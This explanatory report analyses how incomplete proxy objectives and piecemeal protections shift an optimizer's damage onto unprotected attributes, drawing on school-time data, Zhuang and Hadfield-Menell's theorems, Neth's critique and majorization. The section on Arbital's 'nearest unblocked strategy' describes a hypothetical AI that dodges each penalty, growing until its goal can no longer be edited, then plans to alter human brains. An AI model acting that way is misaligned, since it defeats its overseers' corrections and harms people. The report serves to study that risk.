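# How protecting some attributes shifts an optimizer's damage onto the rest

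## Objectives that leave things out, and what it means to protect an attribute

An optimizer is a system that searches for whatever scores highest under some objective. People generally value more attributes of the world than they can measure or write down, so the objective is usually a proxy that depends on only some of them. If the included and omitted attributes draw on the same limited resources, the optimizer can raise its score by depleting the omitted ones. The natural fix is to protect the attributes being harmed, either by adding them to the objective or by forbidding the optimizer to reduce them. But the optimizer still gains from extra resources, and it now has fewer places to take them from. Formal models of this situation differ on whether the attributes still unprotected end up worse off and whether the total damage rises or falls.

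### A school week with a limited number of minutes

Something close to this experiment took place in American elementary schools. The No Child Left Behind Act, in force from 2002, attached consequences to pupils' test results in reading and mathematics. *Instructional Time in Elementary Schools* (Center on Education Policy, 2008) estimates from a survey of 349 school districts that 62% of districts had since given more time to one or both subjects, and that 44% had done so while cutting other parts of the week. Among districts that made each cut, the average weekly reduction was 76 minutes for social studies, 75 for science, 57 for art and music, 50 for recess and 40 for physical education. Another 18% of districts added time without reporting such cuts, so the length of the school week was not a hard limit everywhere. The law also does not explain the whole shift, since Education Week (2024)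 dates the decline in science and social studies to the 1990s, when the push toward standards began.

Suppose a legislature then protects one of the activities that lost out. Sandy Slater and colleagues at the University of Illinois at Chicago studied physical education and recess in 1,761 schools across 47 states. According to Medical Xpress' *State laws mandating P.E., recess linked with increased in-school physical activity* (2011), schools were more likely to offer 150 minutes of physical education a week where a law required it. However, schools that offered that much were 50% less likely to meet the recommendation on recess, and the researchers concluded that schools "appear to compensate" for more of one by giving less of the other. The study compares different schools and does not follow them through a change in the law, so other differences between them may explain part of the pattern.

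The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine*, part of a discussion on the website Edge.org, that a system whose objective depends on only some of its variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Changing a variable outside the objective does not itself lower the optimizer's score, so the optimizer will keep changing it as long as doing so allows any gain, however small. If people care about that variable, the outcome may be very bad. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, quotes Russell's remark as the intuition behind a more formal argument.

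The word "often" matters because the remark is most plausible when the objective rewards unusual values, as *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, points out. An agent that maximizes widget production benefits from taking over the world, while an agent whose target is 15 widgets can reach it with an ordinary factory. But the post adds that even a target of 15 can lead to an unusual goal if production fluctuates. If the agent loses (v − 15)² for producing v widgets, its expected loss equals the variance of v plus the squared distance between the average and 15. The agent therefore benefits from driving the variance to nearly zero, which could reward spare capacity and control over suppliers.

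### The model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, gave the idea a mathematical form. They describe the world by L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L). Each number is the level of one attribute, a measurable feature of the world that people value, and higher is better. The rest of the set-up is as follows:

- A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that rises strictly with every attribute. C plays the part of a budget, since having more of anything uses some of it up.
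- Each attribute i has a floor bᵢ, the lowest value it can take.
- True utility U(s) measures how good the state is for people. It is continuous and rises strictly with every attribute.
- The agent maximizes a proxy objective that depends on only m of the L attributes, with m < L, and rises strictly with each of those. The other n = L − m attributes do not affect it.

The agent begins in a starting state and moves continuously through feasible states, and its proxy score eventually approaches the highest feasible value. The basic model assumes nothing else about the path. True utility does not influence the agent's behavior, and the agent does not aim to reduce the attributes it depletes.

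Suppose the budget is exhausted, so that C(s) = 0, and some omitted attribute k is still above its floor. The agent can lower k by a small amount ε without changing the proxy score. This reduces C, which leaves room to raise some attribute j in the proxy by an amount δ, and that increases the score. The swap changes people's utility by roughly δ times the marginal value of j minus ε times the marginal value of k. Early swaps may well increase utility, but the agent keeps making them after they start to reduce it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor.

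The paper's example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content, and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the budget requires that their squares add up to at most 100. Each further unit of an attribute therefore uses more of the budget than the last, so raising an attribute from 1 to 2 uses 3 units of budget, while raising it from 7 to 8 uses 15. An equal split puts every attribute at 5, for a utility of 20. If the proxy is revenue plus engagement, and the other two attributes fall to zero, revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each and utility is only 14.1. In the simulation, true utility first rises as the system optimizes the proxy, then levels off and drops. The same loss eventually occurs whichever two attributes the designers choose for the proxy.

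The basic model allows waste. An agent can destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the damage then bears no relation to what the agent needed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also study an "efficient" agent, which lowers omitted attributes only to free resources for the attributes in its proxy. The idea of damage *moving* from one attribute to another fits this kind of agent best.

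### Blocking one strategy at a time

AI safety writers raised the worry about repairs informally. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, describes what can happen when designers penalize a behavior they dislike. If the penalty rules out X, the highest-scoring option, the optimizer may choose X′, the option most like X that escapes the penalty.

The article's example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out the garbage. With more computing power it has more options, and the highest-scoring plan becomes giving people heroin. The programmers subtract 100 points for that. The next plan uses cocaine, so they penalize every drug on the official schedule, and the AI's next plan is to research a new, unlisted drug. They penalize any forcible drugging by the AI. The top plan then becomes using a separate machine to give people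 heroin, then paying humans to give it, then running an advertising campaign that persuades people to take it voluntarily. After one more penalty the AI goes back to taking out the garbage, and all seems well. It grows more capable, until the programmers can no longer edit its goal. Its top plan is then to alter human brains so that they produce extreme levels of their own opiates, which none of the penalties covers.

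Arbital lists three preconditions. First, the system must search for whatever serves its goal, so that a neighbor of the blocked option can be chosen for the same reason the blocked option was. Second, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the neighbors, unlike tic-tac-toe, where a designer could check every square. Third, the system must lack a full specification of what people value, because designers who had one could exclude everything of low value with a single instruction.

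A commenter on the article doubts that the problem will come up much, arguing that a design of the form "maximize this, except for these bad solutions" looks hopeless from the start and sensible people will build something else. This objection is about what engineers will choose to build, so the mechanism still applies to any system that people do correct with a series of patches. Arbital notes that people respond to laws in a similar way, by moving to the nearest thing the letter of the law allows.

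The happiness story still differs from the budget model in two ways. First, the programmers block *actions*, and each new plan harms much the same things (health, consent) by a different route. In the budget model, protection covers an attribute, and the harm moves to other attributes. Second, the story has no quantities, so it gives a reason to expect another bad plan after each patch, but no reason to expect that plan to do more or less damage than the last.

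### Two ways to protect an attribute

Protecting an attribute can mean adding it to the objective, so that the agent earns reward for it, or holding it fixed, so that the agent may not reduce it. When an attribute is added to the objective, the agent stops taking from it and may start putting more of the budget into it at the expense of the rest. Holding the attribute fixed also stops the agent from taking from it, but gives the agent no new reason to put more of the budget into it.

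A made-up school district shows the difference. It wants 150 more minutes of reading a week and takes 50 each from science, social studies and art. If a rule freezes science at its old level, social studies and art must lose 75 minutes each. If the state instead puts science on the test, the district may decide that science also deserves 50 extra minutes, and then social studies and art lose 100 each. Both figures assume that the district still insists on 150 more minutes of reading. If it settled for 100 with science frozen, social studies and art would lose 50 each, the same as without the rule.

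There is some evidence on adding science to the objective. *The relationship between time allocated for science in elementary…* (2013) compared American states by whether fourth-grade science results counted toward schools' ratings. In states where the results counted, significantly more teachers spent at least four hours a week on science, while time for reading and mathematics was equivalent across the groups of states. If school weeks were equally long, the extra time for science came from something that did not count toward the ratings.

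Rewarding an attribute may also fail to protect it. Neth notes that a proxy can depend on every attribute and still weigh them wrongly. Suppose two attributes, x and y, share a budget of 10 units, the true utility is x + 3y, and the proxy is 2x + y. Each unit adds more to the proxy when allocated to x, so the agent allocates all 10 there. The attribute y gets nothing even though the proxy rewards it, and true utility is 10 when it could have been 30. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition under which a proxy that is sensitive to every attribute can be catastrophic, meaning that true value approaches its lowest possible level as optimization gets stronger.

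Holding omitted attributes fixed works if it covers all of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an agent that keeps every omitted attribute at its starting level and maximizes true utility as a function of the remaining ones, so every gain in its score is a gain in true utility. They concede that this is hard when the set of attributes is large and partly unknown. In practice, designers would fix only the attributes they had thought of, and the agent could still reduce the others to raise its score.

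### Three claims about concentrated damage

"Protecting some attributes concentrates the damage on the rest" can mean at least three things: each unprotected attribute loses more than before, the worst loss on any single attribute grows, or total harm grows. Total harm, the loss in overall value, equals the sum of the losses on separate attributes only when value is additive. Value is additive in the invented cases below, where an agent draws on attributes A, B, C and D until someone protects D completely.

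| Losses on A, B, C, D before | Losses on A, B, C after | Does each lose more? | Worst single loss | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 4, 4, 4 | yes | 3 → 4 | 12 → 12 |
| 2, 2, 2, 8 | 4, 4, 4 | yes | 8 → 4 | 14 → 12 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 7 | no | 3 → 7 | 12 → 11 |
| 2, 2, 2, 8 | 5, 5, 5 | yes | 8 → 5 | 14 → 15 |

In the second row, all three unprotected attributes got worse, but the protection halved the worst loss and reduced the total. In the third row, the harm to C rose alarmingly, but overall harm fell. So evidence that the unprotected attributes got worse, like the recess figures, is not enough to tell whether the protection was a mistake.

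### Harm compared with what?

A loss also has to be measured against a baseline, and Neth uses two. Actual proxy loss is the utility of the starting state minus the utility of the state the agent ends in. Ideal proxy loss replaces the starting state with the best feasible state, so it is always at least as large as actual proxy loss.

Neth's example has two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, with floors at zero, a budget of 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and true utility x + y. The best feasible state has both at about 3.32, for a utility of 6.64. An agent that maximizes happiness alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. Whether this outcome counts as harm depends on the state it is compared with. Utility is 2.4 lower than in the best state and 1.75 lower than in a starting state of (3, 3), but 0.25 higher than in a starting state of (2, 2).

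Protecting another attribute changes total harm by the same amount whether harm is measured from the starting state or from the best feasible state, because protection changes where the agent ends up but moves neither baseline. The baseline does affect how well protection seems to work on a particular attribute. If the agent again starts at (2, 2) but is forbidden to lower beauty, happiness rises to 4 and utility to 6. Beauty has lost nothing compared with the start, but it is 1.32 below its level in the best feasible state because the rule kept it at 2. A claim about harm is therefore incomplete without its baseline, and each model below has its own.

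## When every unprotected attribute is drained to its minimum

In the basic budget model, protecting one attribute cannot reduce the unprotected ones any further, because the agent drives them to their minimum either way. This follows from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1: if optimization settles at a final state, every attribute outside the proxy objective ends at its minimum.

### The proof

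The proof relies on the swap in which the agent lowers an omitted attribute and uses the freed budget to raise one in its proxy. Neth spells out how the assumptions make that swap possible. Suppose the agent settles at a state with the highest feasible proxy score, and an omitted attribute k is above its minimum there. Lowering k slightly frees some budget, because the budget function C rises strictly with every attribute. Since C is continuous, a small enough increase in a proxy attribute fits within the freed budget. The proxy rises strictly with that attribute, so the new state scores higher, contradicting the assumption that the original score was the highest feasible. So k must be at its minimum.

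None of these steps uses true utility, so, as Neth points out, the theorem also covers proxies that people do not value in themselves. Suppose people care only about x, but designers tell the agent to maximize y because the two usually go together. If x and y compete for the same budget, the agent drives x to its minimum, and the correlation that made y look like a good proxy disappears.

The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions of strict increase, as a reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper, complained. In the reviewer's paraphrase, if moving in one direction always makes more utility available in the others, an optimal agent will move as far as it can in that direction. The theorem applies to omitted attributes that compete with the proxy, but the proof fails for one that uses no budget, because lowering it frees nothing. For example, making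 a recommender's help pages less readable doesn't raise the proxy if readable pages take up no attention, screen space or money.

### Protecting attributes one by one

Suppose the proxy covers m attributes and the designers add one more. Each attribute still outside the proxy was already at its minimum and stays there, so the added protection cannot harm it further. The budget for the newly protected attribute must therefore come from the attributes that were already in the proxy.

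Each attribute added to the proxy reduces total harm if value is additive and the proxy weighs its attributes as people do. The old final state, with the new attribute at its minimum, is still feasible after the addition. The agent leaves that state only if doing so raises the combined value of the attributes in the proxy. Attributes outside the proxy stay at their minimums, so true utility rises by the same amount. Harm stays the same only if the new attribute isn't worth spending any of the budget on.

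In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content recommender example, utility is the sum of four attributes whose squares may add up to at most 100. The final state is easy to calculate if we also assume that every attribute's minimum is zero and that the proxy is the plain sum of the attributes it includes. By Theorem 1, the omitted attributes end at zero, which leaves the whole budget to the m attributes in the proxy. Their sum is highest when they are equal. If each level is x, then mx² = 100 and x = 10/√m, so final utility is mx = 10√m.

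| Protected attributes (m) | Level of each protected attribute | Level of each unprotected attribute | Final utility | Total harm compared with the best state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 0 | 17.3 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 5 | (none left) | 20 | 0 |

In the best state every attribute is at 5, so an unprotected attribute is always 5 below its best level, however many others the designers protect. Net harm is smaller than the sum of those losses because the protected attributes are above their best levels. With only revenue in the proxy, the other three attributes are each 5 too low and revenue is 5 too high, for a net harm of 10. Revenue falls by 2.9 when engagement is added to the proxy and by another 1.3 when diversity is added. The reduction in net harm also shrinks, from 4.1 for the second protected attribute to 3.2 for the third and 2.7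 for the fourth.

The results are less comforting when compared with the starting state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine that the system begins with a chronological or random ranking, with high diversity and well-being. Suppose revenue starts at 2, engagement at 3, diversity at 6 and well-being at 7, which uses 98 of the 100 resource units and gives a utility of 18. The agent then lowers utility by 8 with one attribute protected, 3.9 with two and 0.7 with three. Only a proxy that includes all four improves on the starting state. The paper describes revenue as straightforward to measure and well-being as extremely challenging, so well-being would probably be the last attribute added to the proxy. Until then, well-being would fall from 7 to 0 at every stage, and designers who judged the earlier additions by well-being alone would conclude that those additions had achieved nothing.

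### Protection with the wrong weights

The improvement at each step depends on the proxy's weights. Suppose the recommender's proxy contains revenue and engagement with a weight of 1 each, and the designers add diversity with a weight of w. The agent sets the three levels in proportion to their weights, and final utility is 10(2 + w)/√(2 + w²). That equals 17.3 when w is 1, but it drops below the 14.1 reached before diversity was added once w exceeds 4. At a weight of 10, diversity takes almost the whole budget and utility is 11.9. Well-being is at zero in all of these cases, so the extra damage falls on revenue and engagement, even though the proxy includes both.

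Cross and colleagues prove a theorem about how far such errors can go. For any state in a bounded feasible region where no attribute can rise unless another falls, they construct a proxy that rises with every attribute and reaches its maximum exactly at that state. In the recommender, one such state has revenue at 10 and everything else at zero. A proxy can therefore include all four attributes and still produce a utility of 10, the same as a proxy that includes only revenue. Their own example is a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction but gives up satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The theorem proves only that such proxies exist, and Cross and colleagues leave open how often training would produce one.

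Forbidding reductions avoids the problem of choosing weights but can lose more utility than it preserves. Suppose x and y share a budget of 10 units, true utility is 3x + y, and the agent maximizes x. With no protection for y, the agent puts everything into x and utility is 30. A rule that keeps y at 5 leaves only 5 units for x, and utility falls to 20. An agent with the correct weights for both would have left y at zero.

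### When value is a product

When utility is a sum, each attribute contributes independently of the others. Suppose instead that utility is the *product* of the recommender's four levels. The best state still has all four at 5, which gives a utility of 625. But if the proxy omits even one attribute, that attribute ends at zero, and so does the product. Utility is therefore 0 when the designers protect one, two or three attributes, and 625 when they protect all four.

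This depends on the floors being exactly zero. If each floor is 1, final utility is 9.8 with one attribute protected, 49 with two, 190 with three and 625 with four. Each additional protected attribute now raises utility, but the later ones raise it far more than the earlier ones, the opposite of the pattern in the additive case.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that losing any one of certain dimensions of human value would make the future worthless. One of his examples is a mind with nearly all human values except boredom, which finds the best possible experience and replays it forever. He claims this for more than one dimension, but not for every dimension.

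*No Easy Eutopia* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, examines how hard it would be to reach a near-ideal future. In its toy model, the value of the future is the product of N independent factors, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. The expected average of the factors is 0.5 for any N, but their expected product is 1/2ᴺ. With five factors that is about 0.03, and even a future at the 99.9th percentile reaches only about 0.48. The essay compares this to a person whose life goes well in every respect except for severe depression or chronic pain. The comparison supports strong interactions between factors more than a strict product, since most people would not call such a life worthless.

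If only some attributes are essential, the order of protection matters a great deal. Suppose the recommender's utility is well-being multiplied by the sum of the other three attributes. Protecting revenue, engagement and diversity leaves utility at zero, because well-being is still zero. Protecting just revenue and well-being gives a utility of 50, out of a possible 87.

### When the floor can be arbitrarily low

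With the floors at zero, an omitted attribute can lose only what it had. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 covers attributes that can fall much further. It assumes that for every utility level u, the set of feasible states (C(s) ≤ 0) with true utility of at least u (U(s) ≥ u) is compact. Under this assumption, omitting even one attribute can lead to an unlimited loss. For any incomplete proxy, any omitted attribute k and any utility u, however low, there is a level B such that if the floor of k is below B, optimization eventually brings true utility down to u or less.

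A set of states is compact if it is bounded (it fits inside some finite box) and closed (it includes its own edges). Here, compactness means that changing the world far enough in any one direction eventually leads to states that either require more resources than are available or are worth less than u. This condition does not depend on the floors.

Neth's example of happiness x and beauty y, with a budget of 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, meets the boundedness condition. Neither feature can exceed about 4.32, because 2 to the power of 4.32 is about 20. If x + y must be at least u, neither can fall below u − 4.32, so the set is bounded. Neth contrasts this with a budget of x + y ≤ 5, a true utility of x + 2y and a proxy of y alone. Each unit moved from x to y raises true utility by 1, and this can continue without limit, so the set is unbounded. Lowering the minimum of x therefore raises utility, from 10 when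 the minimum is 0 to 20 when it is −10.

The proof that compactness leads to unlimited loss starts with the set of feasible states whose utility is at least u. Because this set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy score. From that state, the agent can lower k slightly and raise an attribute in the proxy, provided the minimum of k is low enough. A higher score is therefore feasible, and the agent's score eventually exceeds the highest in the set. From then on, every state the agent reaches has utility below u. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct an incomplete proxy and a path on which the proxy score approaches its maximum while true utility keeps returning to u or more.

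The happiness example also shows how lopsided the trades become. If the agent maximizes happiness and the floor for beauty is 0, happiness reaches 4.25. If the floor is −100, happiness reaches 4.32 and utility is about −95.7. The agent has sacrificed 100 units of beauty for less than a tenth of a unit of happiness. (The recommender's budget cannot produce this result, because squaring makes a level of −3 use as much budget as a level of 3.)

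If we add a third feature, freedom, with the same kind of cost and the same floor of −100, utility is about −196 when the proxy covers only happiness, −93 when it also covers beauty, and 8.2 when it covers all three. Each protection still reduces total harm. But while one feature is left unprotected, the remaining harm depends almost entirely on that feature's floor, and it has no upper limit if the floor can be arbitrarily low.

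Compactness is hard to judge directly, so Proposition 1 in the same paper gives a set of conditions that guarantee it. They rely on *sensitivity*, which measures how much utility changes per unit of budget moved into or out of an attribute. Formally, it is the marginal utility of the attribute divided by its marginal cost, (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ). In the recommender, sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ), so a unit of budget is worth about 0.5 to an attribute at level 1 and 0.05 to an attribute at level 10. The proposition requires three things:

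- The sensitivity of each attribute never rises as its level rises, and it tends to zero.
- Utility and cost are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute.
- The marginal cost of every attribute stays above some fixed positive number.

Sensitivity can fall because people care less about each extra unit or because each extra unit uses more of the budget. In either case, an agent that keeps moving budget from one attribute to another eventually moves it from where it is worth more to where it is worth less. The third condition ensures the amount of budget moved keeps growing, so the losses add up without limit. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Neth's exponential budget violates the third, since changes in beauty use almost no budget when beauty is very low, but it still satisfies compactness.

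The NeurIPS reviewer who paraphrased Theorem 1 found Theorem 2 close to circular, reading it as the claim that moving far enough ruins utility unless it is possible to move that far without ruining it. This describes compactness fairly, but it is less fair to Proposition 1, which identifies particular preferences and costs that lead to trouble.

### Neth's objections to compactness

Neth argues, in an article forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, that compactness is both too weak and too strong as an explanation of why proxies fail. It is too weak because a floor can prevent the harm. The happiness example satisfies compactness, yet an agent that starts at (2, 2) leaves people slightly better off. Theorem 2 guarantees harm only if the floor is low enough, and real floors may not be. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* acknowledges this by listing a sufficiently low floor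 as a second criterion, whereas its earlier supplement, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), called compactness "the key criterion" in the theorem.

Compactness is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound. If no state has utility below some value u, the set in the theorem becomes the whole feasible region, which extends downward forever and so cannot be compact. But a proxy can still do damage when utility is bounded. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e⁻⁽ˣ⁺ʸ⁾), which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks every state in the same order. The best state still has both features at 3.32, and the proxy still pushes the agent to a corner of the feasible region. Bounded utilities are also preferable for an independent reason, since unbounded ones cause problems for decisions under uncertainty.

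The second objection does not make Theorem 2 false. Unlimited loss is impossible when utility has a lower bound, so a theorem about unlimited loss has to exclude that case. But designers cannot use the theorem to determine whether an incomplete proxy will cause some ordinary, limited harm, and Neth proposes two other conditions for that purpose.

**Minimal Balance** holds if every feasible state that maximizes true utility has at least one omitted attribute above its floor. By Theorem 1, the agent ends with all omitted attributes at their floors, so under Minimal Balance its final state cannot be one of the best. The happiness example satisfies the condition because beauty is at 3.32 in the best state. Neth also gives an example that violates it. Suppose the budget constraint is 2ˣ⁺³ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy omits x. Raising x uses so much of the budget that the best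 state has x at its floor of zero, so maximizing y does no harm and protecting x would be pointless.

**Actual Balance** compares the outcome with the starting state. It holds if some omitted attribute starts above its floor and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the start. In the happiness example, it holds for a start of (3, 3) and fails for a start of (2, 2), because utility with beauty at zero is at most 4.25.

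These conditions require less of utility than compactness does. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states, and Minimal Balance requires only knowing which states are best. Neth defends Minimal Balance by comparing attributes to parties bargaining over fixed resources, where a good settlement would not leave all the unrepresented parties with nothing. The defense of Actual Balance is more conservative. It holds that the present state of the world is already somewhat well-rounded, and that this may be for reasons nobody has measured. That is plausible for a recommender that starts from high well-being, but much less plausible when the starting state is poor.

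Actual Balance can also miss harm when the proxy omits several attributes. Suppose all four of the recommender's attributes start at 4, for a utility of 16. Draining any one of them could still leave utility as high as 17.3, so Actual Balance fails. Yet optimizing a proxy that covers only two attributes drains the other two, and utility ends at 14.1, below the start. If a third attribute is also protected, utility ends at 17.3, above the start.

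Minimal Balance guarantees a positive ideal proxy loss, which is Neth's measure of harm relative to the best state. Actual Balance guarantees a positive actual proxy loss, which is measured relative to the starting state. Ideal proxy loss is also the most utility worth giving up to discover true utility and maximize it instead of the proxy. In the recommender with revenue and engagement protected, this loss is 5.9. Adding diversity would recover 3.2 of it, and then adding well-being would recover the other 2.7.

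All of these results describe where optimization ends, but Neth notes that they do not show how quickly it gets there. The agent in Theorem 1 drains every unprotected attribute to its minimum because more of a proxy attribute always raises its score. An agent that needs only a fixed amount of the proxy attributes can stop before that point.

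## When the agent needs a fixed amount, and fewer attributes supply it

Suppose an agent needs exactly 12 units of some resource and gains nothing from more. If someone protects one of the attributes it draws on, the agent makes up the shortfall from the others, as the invented school district did when a rule froze science. The model below generalizes that example. It was derived for this report and is not a published result, but each step is standard mathematics.

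### The model

The agent must obtain R units in total from n identical unprotected attributes. Protecting an attribute here means holding it fixed, not rewarding it, so protection doesn't change R. The baseline for harm is the state before the agent takes anything.

Each further unit from the same attribute takes the agent more effort than the last, as when a miner has to dig deeper. An agent that takes 5 units from one attribute and 3 from another could save effort by taking 4 from each, because the fifth unit from the first takes more effort than a fourth from the second. The agent can keep saving effort this way until every unprotected attribute loses the same amount, R/n. With R = 12 and three unprotected attributes, each loses 4. Protecting one of them raises the loss to 6 for each of the other two.

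Damage can concentrate on these attributes because they can still fall further, unlike those that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent has already reduced to their minimums.

The even spread depends on the assumption that each further unit taken from an attribute requires more effort than the last. If each further unit took less effort, the agent would take all 12 units from a single attribute. Protecting any of the others would then make no difference, and protecting that one would shift all 12 units to another attribute.

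### Total harm as the number of attributes falls

Suppose that taking x units from an attribute does harm xᵖ, and that total harm is the sum over attributes. Then

total harm = n × (R/n)ᵖ = Rᵖ × n¹⁻ᵖ.

If p is above 1, harm is convex, meaning that each further unit taken from an attribute hurts more than the last. The exponent 1 − p is then negative, so total harm rises as n falls. If p is exactly 1, total harm is always R. If p is below 1, the first units do the most damage and total harm falls with each protection. For R = 12:

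| Unprotected attributes (n) | Loss on each | Total squared harm (p = 2) | Total linear harm (p = 1) | Total square-root harm (p = ½) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 6 | 2 | 24 | 12 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 48 | 12 | 6 |
| 1 | 12 | 144 | 12 | 3.5 |

In all three harm columns, each unprotected attribute loses more as n falls, so the worst single loss also grows. How the total harm changes depends on the column. With squared harm, going from three unprotected attributes to two removes the 16 units of harm on the newly protected attribute but raises the harm on each of the other two from 16 to 36, so the total rises by 24. With square-root harm, the same step removes 2 units and adds only about 0.45 to each of the other two, so the total falls by about 1.1.

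With squared harm, each added protection also raises the total by more than the one before. Protecting the first of twelve attributes raises it from 12 to 13.1, which would be easy to miss, while protecting the eleventh raises it from 72 to 144. Someone who protected a few attributes, saw little change and concluded that the method was safe would be extrapolating from the steps that add the least harm.

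### Which harms are convex?

Diminishing returns make harm convex. If people have plenty of something, the first unit they lose is the one they value least, and later losses cut into what they need more. Many harms are probably convex, but to varying degrees.

Road wear rises steeply with load. New Zealand's charges for heavy vehicles originated in American research that found damage rising with the fourth power of axle load, according to *The relationship between vehicle axle loadings and pavement wear on local roads* (2017), a report from the country's transport agency, NZTA. Suppose a truck carries the same weight on three axles instead of six. The load on each axle doubles and the wear from each rises 16-fold, so the total damage is eight times as great. The American research covered a limited range of roads and vehicles, and NZTA found a higher exponent for pavements with short lives.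 So p may depend on how fragile an attribute is as well as on the kind of harm.

Taxes are another case, with revenue as the fixed need. A post from the Tax Policy Center, an American research group, uses an invented food economy in which a 10% tax on pizza stops one sale that was worth $0.50 to the economy. Raising the tax to 20% stops another worth $1.50, so doubling the rate quadruples the harm to $2. (The post says the numbers were chosen to make the factor exactly four.) To raise $6, it recommends a 5% tax on pizzas, tacos and hamburgers over a 20% tax on pizzas alone.

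Exempting tacos and hamburgers amounts to protecting them. If each doubling of the tax rate quadruples the harm, a 20% tax on a food does 16 times the harm of a 5% tax, so taxing only pizza at 20% does about five times the harm of taxing all three foods at 5%. The fixed-need model with squared harm would predict only three times the harm, because it assumes the rate triples. The rate has to quadruple because some customers stop buying pizza, and those who remain must pay more to make up the revenue.

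In farming, concentrating the damage can help. The attributes are parcels of land, the fixed need is a quantity of food, and protecting a parcel means leaving it wild. Conservationists distinguish *land sharing*, which farms a large area gently, from *land sparing*, which farms a smaller area intensively and leaves the rest wild. *Conserving the Birds of Uganda’s Banana-Coffee Arc* compares the two at equal production. At every production target, more of the species harmed by farming had larger total populations under sparing than under sharing. More of the species that benefit from farming did better under sharing, but a majority of all species did better under sparing.

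The model predicts that result for a species that mostly disappears as soon as farming begins. Once the birds have left a parcel, farming it more intensively does them little further harm. But *Sustainable high-yield farming is essential for bending the curve of biodiversity loss*, a 2025 review, notes that raising yields almost always reduces biodiversity on the farmed land. Evidence of damage there would therefore be a poor reason to reject land sparing.

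### Majorization and Karamata's inequality

The result for convex harm holds even when harm is not a power of x. We can state the general version with a list of the losses on every attribute, entering 0 for the protected ones. With three unprotected attributes, the list is (4, 4, 4), and protecting one changes it to (6, 6, 0).

One list *majorizes* another if the two have the same total and, when both are sorted from largest to smallest, the first list's largest entry is at least the second's, the sum of its top two is at least the sum of the second's top two, and so on. Here (6, 6, 0) majorizes (4, 4, 4), since 6 is more than 4 and 6 + 6 is more than 4 + 4. *Inequalities of Karamata, Schur and Muirhead, and Some Applications* (Kadelburg, Đukić and colleagues, 2005) points out that every list of nonnegative numbers majorizes the even split of the same total.

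Karamata's inequality states that if list a majorizes list b, and f is a convex function, then

f(a₁) + … + f(aₙ) ≥ f(b₁) + … + f(bₙ).

If harm is convex in load and the agent spreads its load evenly before some attributes are protected, moving the same load onto fewer attributes never lowers the total harm. If harm is strictly convex, the total always rises.

Simon (2023), in *A Tale of Three Coauthors*, gives a short proof by averaging. The list (4, 4, 4) is the average of (6, 6, 0), (6, 0, 6) and (0, 6, 6). These three lists have equal total harm because the attributes are identical and only the order changes. When the harm function is convex, the harm from an average is at most the average of the harms, so (4, 4, 4) cannot do more harm than (6, 6, 0). The same argument works whenever one list majorizes another, because a list majorizes exactly the weighted averages of its own reorderings.

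The pessimistic result depends on how the losses were distributed before protection. Suppose one attribute is much easier to draw on than the others, and the losses are (1, 1, 10). Protecting the third attribute might change them to (6, 6, 0). The load now falls on fewer attributes, but the new list does not majorize the old one, since its largest entry is 6 rather than 10. Total squared harm falls from 102 to 72. Majorization guarantees the pessimistic result if the protected attribute was losing no more than any of the others, each remaining attribute loses at least as much as before, and the total loss stays the same.

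When neither list majorizes the other, knowing that harm is convex is not enough to tell which list is worse, because the answer depends on the exact shape of harm. Kadelburg and colleagues give (4, 4, 1) and (5, 2, 2) as a pair that cannot be ranked. If harm is x², the two are equally bad, with a total of 33 each. If harm is x³, (5, 2, 2) is worse, at 141 against 129. If harm is x to the power 1.5, (4, 4, 1) is slightly worse. Simon notes that Karamata also proved the converse of the inequality, which implies that for every pair majorization cannot rank, some two convex harm functions give opposite rankings.

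The agent splits its load evenly to save itself effort, but the same theory shows that when harm is convex, an even split also does the least total harm of any split over the same attributes. The squared-harm column in the table is therefore the best case for each n. The worst case puts the whole load on one attribute, so with six attributes unprotected, total squared harm could be anywhere from 24 to 144.

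Protection might also force the agent to take more than before, for instance because the remaining attributes are poorer substitutes. Kadelburg and colleagues give a version of the inequality that covers this case, provided f is increasing as well as convex. The result may not hold if the agent responds by taking less.

### When the remaining attributes cannot supply enough

So far each attribute could supply any amount. Suppose instead that each can supply at most 5 units before it reaches its floor. Three unprotected attributes can still supply the 12 units the agent needs, but two can supply only 10, so at that point protection starts to limit what the agent obtains.

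| Unprotected attributes (n) | Units the agent obtains | Loss on each | Total squared harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| 6 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| 3 | 12 | 4 | 48 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
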